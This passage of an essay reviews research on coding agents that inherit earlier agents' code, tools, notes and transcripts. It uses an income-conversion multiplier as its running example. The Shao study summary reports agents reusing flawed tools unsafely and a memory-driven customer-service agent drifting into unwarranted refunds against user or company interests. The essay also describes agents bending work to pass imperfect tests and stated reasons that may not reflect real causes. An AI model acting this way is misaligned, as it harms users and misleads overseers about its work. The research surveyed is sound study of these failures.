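Mason interprets the contradictions in the Claude Code prompt as an example of Conway's law, because the prompt looks like the work of separate teams that each added a feature without checking the others' text. That may be right, but the paper has no evidence about who wrote which lines, and a single author who forgot what they had written months earlier could produce the same contradictions.

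### An extension of Conway's law to agents

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose a testable version of Conway's law, which they call the Augmented Conway Effect. Conway looked at which people talk to each other. Wang and Liu hypothesize that two other networks may also shape software: which agents receive work from whom, and which agents draw on the same context.

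If the developers of the food and childcare programs share an office and talk every day, Conway would expect them to end up with one income conversion. But the agency may get two if each developer hands the work to a different agent and neither agent sees the other's files. Teams that never speak might also get matching code, because all their agents read one instruction file that contains the 4.3 conversion factor.

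To test this, researchers would record which people talk to each other, which tasks each agent gets, and what each agent reads. They would then check whether the agents' tasks and reading help predict which parts of the software change together or conflict, after controlling for human communication. If they don't, the extension adds nothing to the original law. Nobody seems to have run this test. Chacón Sartori's experiment shows that agents can write incompatible code when they lack a shared text, but it had no human teams, so it can't separate the effects of the agents' tasks and reading from those of human communication.

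### A compiler written by sixteen agents

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a much larger project, in which 16 copies of Claude worked in parallel on a compiler for the C programming language. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, they wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux operating system.

Each session began in a fresh workspace, so the agents depended on what their predecessors had left them. Carlini told them to keep notes on the project's state and update them often. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file, which kept others from starting the same task. Agents that got stuck often kept a list of failed approaches. These lists are especially useful because finished code seldom shows rejected alternatives.

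Carlini also relied heavily on tests to keep the agents on course, and found that the tests had to be nearly perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. The agents tended to duplicate code already in the program, so Carlini assigned one of them to merge the duplicates. Towards the end, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked before.

The C compiler project shows that agents without lasting memory can extend one another's work for weeks. But a C compiler is a favorable case, because the language has a published definition and existing compilers show the correct output. An agent can therefore check whether a line is correct without knowing why a predecessor wrote it. It can't use a reference compiler to determine whether an agency should multiply weekly amounts by 4.3 or 52/12 to get monthly ones.

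### How often agents reuse what they save

Agents can also build up tool code over many unrelated tasks. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks from two collections, one set in a simulated software company and the other in banking, consulting and law. In one condition, the researchers gave the agents a folder that persisted between tasks and encouraged them, in their instructions, to save reusable tools there.

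| Tasks and model | Tools created | Tools used in a later task |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Banking, consulting and law, Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 |
| Banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 |

Of the 75 tools, 42 reached a later task. The tools did not detectably improve the agents' scores, and with GPT-5.5, calls to saved tools failed somewhat more often than newly written commands did. An operator who learned this might disable the folder, and then nothing would accumulate in it.

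In *SEAR* (2026), which studies agents that write programs for robots, the final programs used only 16 to 21 percent of the modules in the library they had inherited, and the top tenth of skills accounted for 40 to 68 percent of all uses. In *LAGO* (2026), between 79 and 86 percent of the helpers that carried out subtasks came from a saved library. Agents could use only a small share of a library's contents even when most of their subtask helpers come from it, if they ignore most of the library and constantly rely on a small core.

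The code that agents reuse most seems to consist of basic routines. In *SEAR*, the skills that agents carried over from one robot simulator to another were mostly for controlling motors and gripping objects. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), on agents that solve scientific problems, reports that older systems used most of their tools only once or twice. With a method designed to save more general tools, such as unit conversions, many tools were used 10 to 50 times or more. A script that converts weekly income to monthly income is a tool of this kind. If an agent saved one that multiplies by 4.3, later agents would be more likely to reuse it than most of the library.

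### Faults that later agents inherit

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents reuse unsafe tools. They built 25 cases, each based on a known type of security flaw. The agent first got a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save a tool for it. The agent then got a similar task that might be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive that could place a file outside the intended folder.

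Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks on average. The saved tool had a flaw in 34.5 percent of the tasks, and in another 31 percent the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. These rates come from cases that the researchers designed to be risky, and the models are now old. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest unsafe rate of the eight models, also judged the results. The figures also don't show how much reusing tools added to the danger, since an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistake.

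One of the additional examples from Shao and colleagues is closer to a benefits rule. An agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The list was reasonable when the agent wrote it but became a poor rule when the cases changed, much like a pay rule written with factory wages in mind.

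Saved experience can have a similar effect without any code. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent kept a memory of past cases and the ratings they received. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began to favor refunds in general. In related tests, agents with such memories acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8 percent of cases on average. The rate fell to 51.4 percent when the researchers told the agents to treat the memories as references and decide for themselves.

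Deleting a bad piece of advice may not undo its influence. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, had an agent write short pieces of advice after each round of computer tasks and read all of its earlier advice before the next. Its performance rose until the third round, then fell back almost to where it had started. Deleting the pieces the researchers identified as harmful recovered only 17 percent of the loss. They attribute this to the agent having read the bad advice before writing later pieces, which repeated its mistakes without mentioning their source.

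The same could happen with a multiplier. One note tells agents to multiply weekly pay by 4.3. A later agent reads it and writes a second note telling agents to multiply pay received every two weeks by 2.15. If somebody deletes the first note, the 2.15 remains and is harder to explain than the 4.3 was. Shang and colleagues point out that existing libraries don't record which entries an agent had read when it wrote a new one, so it is hard to find the notes that were based on a deleted one. Their experiment was small, with 50 tasks used to produce advice and 25 for the final test, and the 17 percent could be different elsewhere. But *SkillFlow* (2026) also reports that incorrect early skills can do lasting damage to later performance, and that small libraries which agents keep revising work better than large ones.

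Checking new entries before other agents can see them appears to help. Shang and colleagues admitted advice only if it passed a format check, a trial on separate tasks and a review by a language model, and then kept only the entries that improved results when used together. Performance then rose in all five rounds, with a library about a fifth of the size. Such a trial can reject advice that makes an agent fail, but it would accept the figure of 4.3 whenever the test cases are far enough from the income limit.

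### What people and agents publish for others to reuse

Many people now share skill files, which contain instructions and sometimes scripts for an agent to use. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 138,133 of them from public sources and checked them automatically for 31 kinds of defect. They found at least one defect in 91.8 percent of the files. That figure overstates the problem, because one of the most common defects was repeating the skill's name as a heading. About half the files had a more serious defect, a description that didn't tell agents when to use the skill.

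Some files contained details from the situation in which they were first written, such as a path to a folder on the author's computer, the name of a particular AI model, or a password. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that many of these skills began as conversations in which a developer solved one problem and then saved the result for general use. If they are right, choices that suited one case commonly become rules for others in this way.

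About 14 percent of the files were marked as generated with AI's help. Marked files were 2.3 times as likely as unmarked ones to have safety defects, and 2.8 times as likely to have defects that tied them to one system. The unmarked group must also include AI-written files, and careless authors may be more likely to leave the mark in, so the comparison doesn't show that AI writes worse skills than people do.

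*SoK* (2026) warns of "skill debt" in libraries that grow without supervision. It cites a benchmark in which agents that wrote their own skills scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents without any skills, and only one of five setups improved. Agents have done better in settings such as computer games, where a program can immediately check whether a skill works. Most rules in a benefits office can't be checked as clearly.

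### Would agents preserve a choice as legacy code does?

*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents will leave behind a new kind of obscure code. In one example, a component that produces decimals is connected to one that accepts only whole numbers. Human developers might ask the other team what it needs. An agent with no memory of the project and nobody to ask may add a small conversion that lets the program run. The next agent finds the conversion and builds on it.

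In the benefit program, such a patch might drop the cents from weekly pay. The program would then calculate the monthly income of someone who earns $602.50 a week as $2,588.60 instead of $2,590.75, and would approve an application it should refuse, though no one had decided to loosen the rule. Wang and colleagues present no measurements, but other studies support several steps of their argument. The agents in the specification experiment filled gaps with their own defaults, and those in the security tests reused tools without accounting for changed circumstances. Xia and Miller also found that projects accept many agent-written changes without review, and most people would not read a compiler of 100,000 lines even if asked.

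There is less evidence that agents treat what they inherit as authoritative. In *SEAR*, between 83 and 93 percent of the programs that Claude Opus wrote with inherited notes contained names from those notes that did not appear in comparable programs written without them. The notes clearly influenced the code, but an agent may copy a name because it is convenient. By the end, the same agents had also replaced around a hundred skills or more with newer versions in each line of inheritance.

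Inherited code and instructions may not stay fixed, because agents can easily change them. Weihao Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loosely-Structured Software*, describe systems that keep most of their logic in plain files, which agents can read and rewrite while they work. Existing systems already do some of this. The library in *LAGO* started one run with 123 entries, shrank to about 80 when the system removed duplicates, and ended with 86. Anthropic reorganized Claude Code's single-block prompt into 12 sections between two of the versions that Mason compared. Models can also translate a good deal of old COBOL. Code written by agents has so far lasted about as long as code written by people.

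Agents can also read quickly and cheaply. The model calls for Mason's survey of three system prompts cost 27 cents, excluding one run covered by a subscription. An agency could have agents search all its software for every income conversion, including the copies that use 2.15 or 51.6/12. This makes legacy code much less obscure, even when the few people who can read a program may be about to retire.

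This is a strong reply when the difficulty is finding out what a program does, but it helps less with a number that looks normal. Most of the problems Mason found were contradictions or repetitions, which a reader can detect by comparing two passages. A single 4.3 doesn't contradict another passage, so an agent would have to check why the number isn't 52/12, and it may not have been asked to do that.

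Making code easier to edit also doesn't settle who may edit it. An agent told to keep all tests passing will restore the 4.3 if a test expects $2,580. Without such a test, an agent tidying the code might switch to 52/12 because it is more accurate, and people who earned $600 a week would lose their benefits. A group of agents could therefore keep changing its rules without anyone deciding that they should change, which is the opposite of an old agency's problem.

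Wang and Liu would handle both problems by separating what agents can find from what binds them. An agent could propose a multiplier, but it would become official only when a person responsible for that part of the system accepted it, and the record would show who accepted it and when. If the number later changed, agents would have to recheck any work that depended on it. Nobody has yet tested this design at scale, but it gives a sensible answer to whether a number in a shared script is a goal of the agents that use it. Until somebody with authority has considered it, the 4.3 is not a goal but a rule the group follows, like a forgotten choice in an agency's program.

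### Does a transcript give the real reason?

An AI collective has one clear advantage over the managers of 1985 because its operator can save everything an agent read and wrote. A saved transcript of the session in which an agent wrote the income conversion might show that the agent opened Virginia's regulation and copied the multiplier from it. That would be better evidence than most agencies have for any of their old rules, because it dates from when the agent made the choice and anyone can look up the regulation.

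The transcript might instead show that the agent opened nothing and wrote that 4.3 is the standard multiplier. The agent wrote this before the code, but it may not be what led to the number. A language model may produce 4.3 because the number was common in its training text, and it might have done so with a different justification or none.

Researchers could check whether the agent's stated reason was the real one by running the session again without the sentence about the standard multiplier, or with a regulation that specifies 4.333. This would be impossible with a person. If the number changes with the regulation, the regulation mattered, but if 4.3 appears every time, the stated reason probably had little to do with it. They would need the same model and files, and several runs, since a model's output can vary. None of the studies described here did this, so it remains unclear how often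 agents' stated reasons for such choices are the real ones.

An explanation that an agent produces later is weaker evidence because a new session, even with the same model, has no access to the old one and can only read the code and guess. Asked about the 4.3, it may find that Virginia uses this number and conclude that the programmer followed Virginia's rule. Virginia's use of the number is true and easy to check, which makes the conclusion about the programmer seem better supported than it is. One practitioner in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* accepts generated explanations as a starting point but not as "a substitute for the team deciding what it believes".

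Saved transcripts can also mislead later agents. An agent may consider three multipliers in a session and reject two, and a later agent that searches the transcripts could mistake a rejected one for the decision. Wang and Liu list this kind of mistake among the likely failures of teams that use agents. They would keep transcripts for audits but give them no official standing.

### Tools for recording reasons

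Several tools try to preserve more than the code. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) compares them by when they make a record and who writes it. Spec Kit and Kiro record requirements before an agent starts to program. SpecStory saves conversations between developers and AI, while Bram keeps agents' sessions together with people's approvals. DeepWiki and Google's Code Wiki generate documentation from the finished code, so they can describe a value such as 4.3 but could not record the decision to use it as it was made.

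In Cognitive Tours, which Storey built, people do most of the writing. A developer marks important points, such as a user's need, a design decision, a test or an open question, and links them to the relevant files. The developer can then arrange some of these points into a tour with commentary for colleagues. AI looks for descriptions that no longer match the code and for recent work that nobody has recorded. It then asks the developer what they decided, why, and what else they considered. It drafts an answer only if the developer asks for one.

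Storey saw the need for this while preparing the tool for a university course. In one evening of work with AI, Storey made more than 20 sets of changes and recorded none of the reasons. The next day the tool compared the changes with the existing records and put one decision at the top of its list. The software now had a separate site and database for each student team, which contradicted a design record that was still marked as valid and would have misled a colleague who joined that day.

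The separate databases were a stopgap, chosen because they were quick to set up, and Storey intended to replace them with a single one. A later developer couldn't have learned this from the code, and might well have mistaken the separation for a privacy policy and worked hard to preserve it.

Storey doesn't yet claim that the tool reduces lost understanding, and plans to compare tours written by people with tours generated by AI. The evidence so far is one developer's six months of using a tool of their own. Even then, Storey found the recording tedious and put off answering the questions for some days. Agents that made twenty such changes every night would soon produce more questions than one person could answer.
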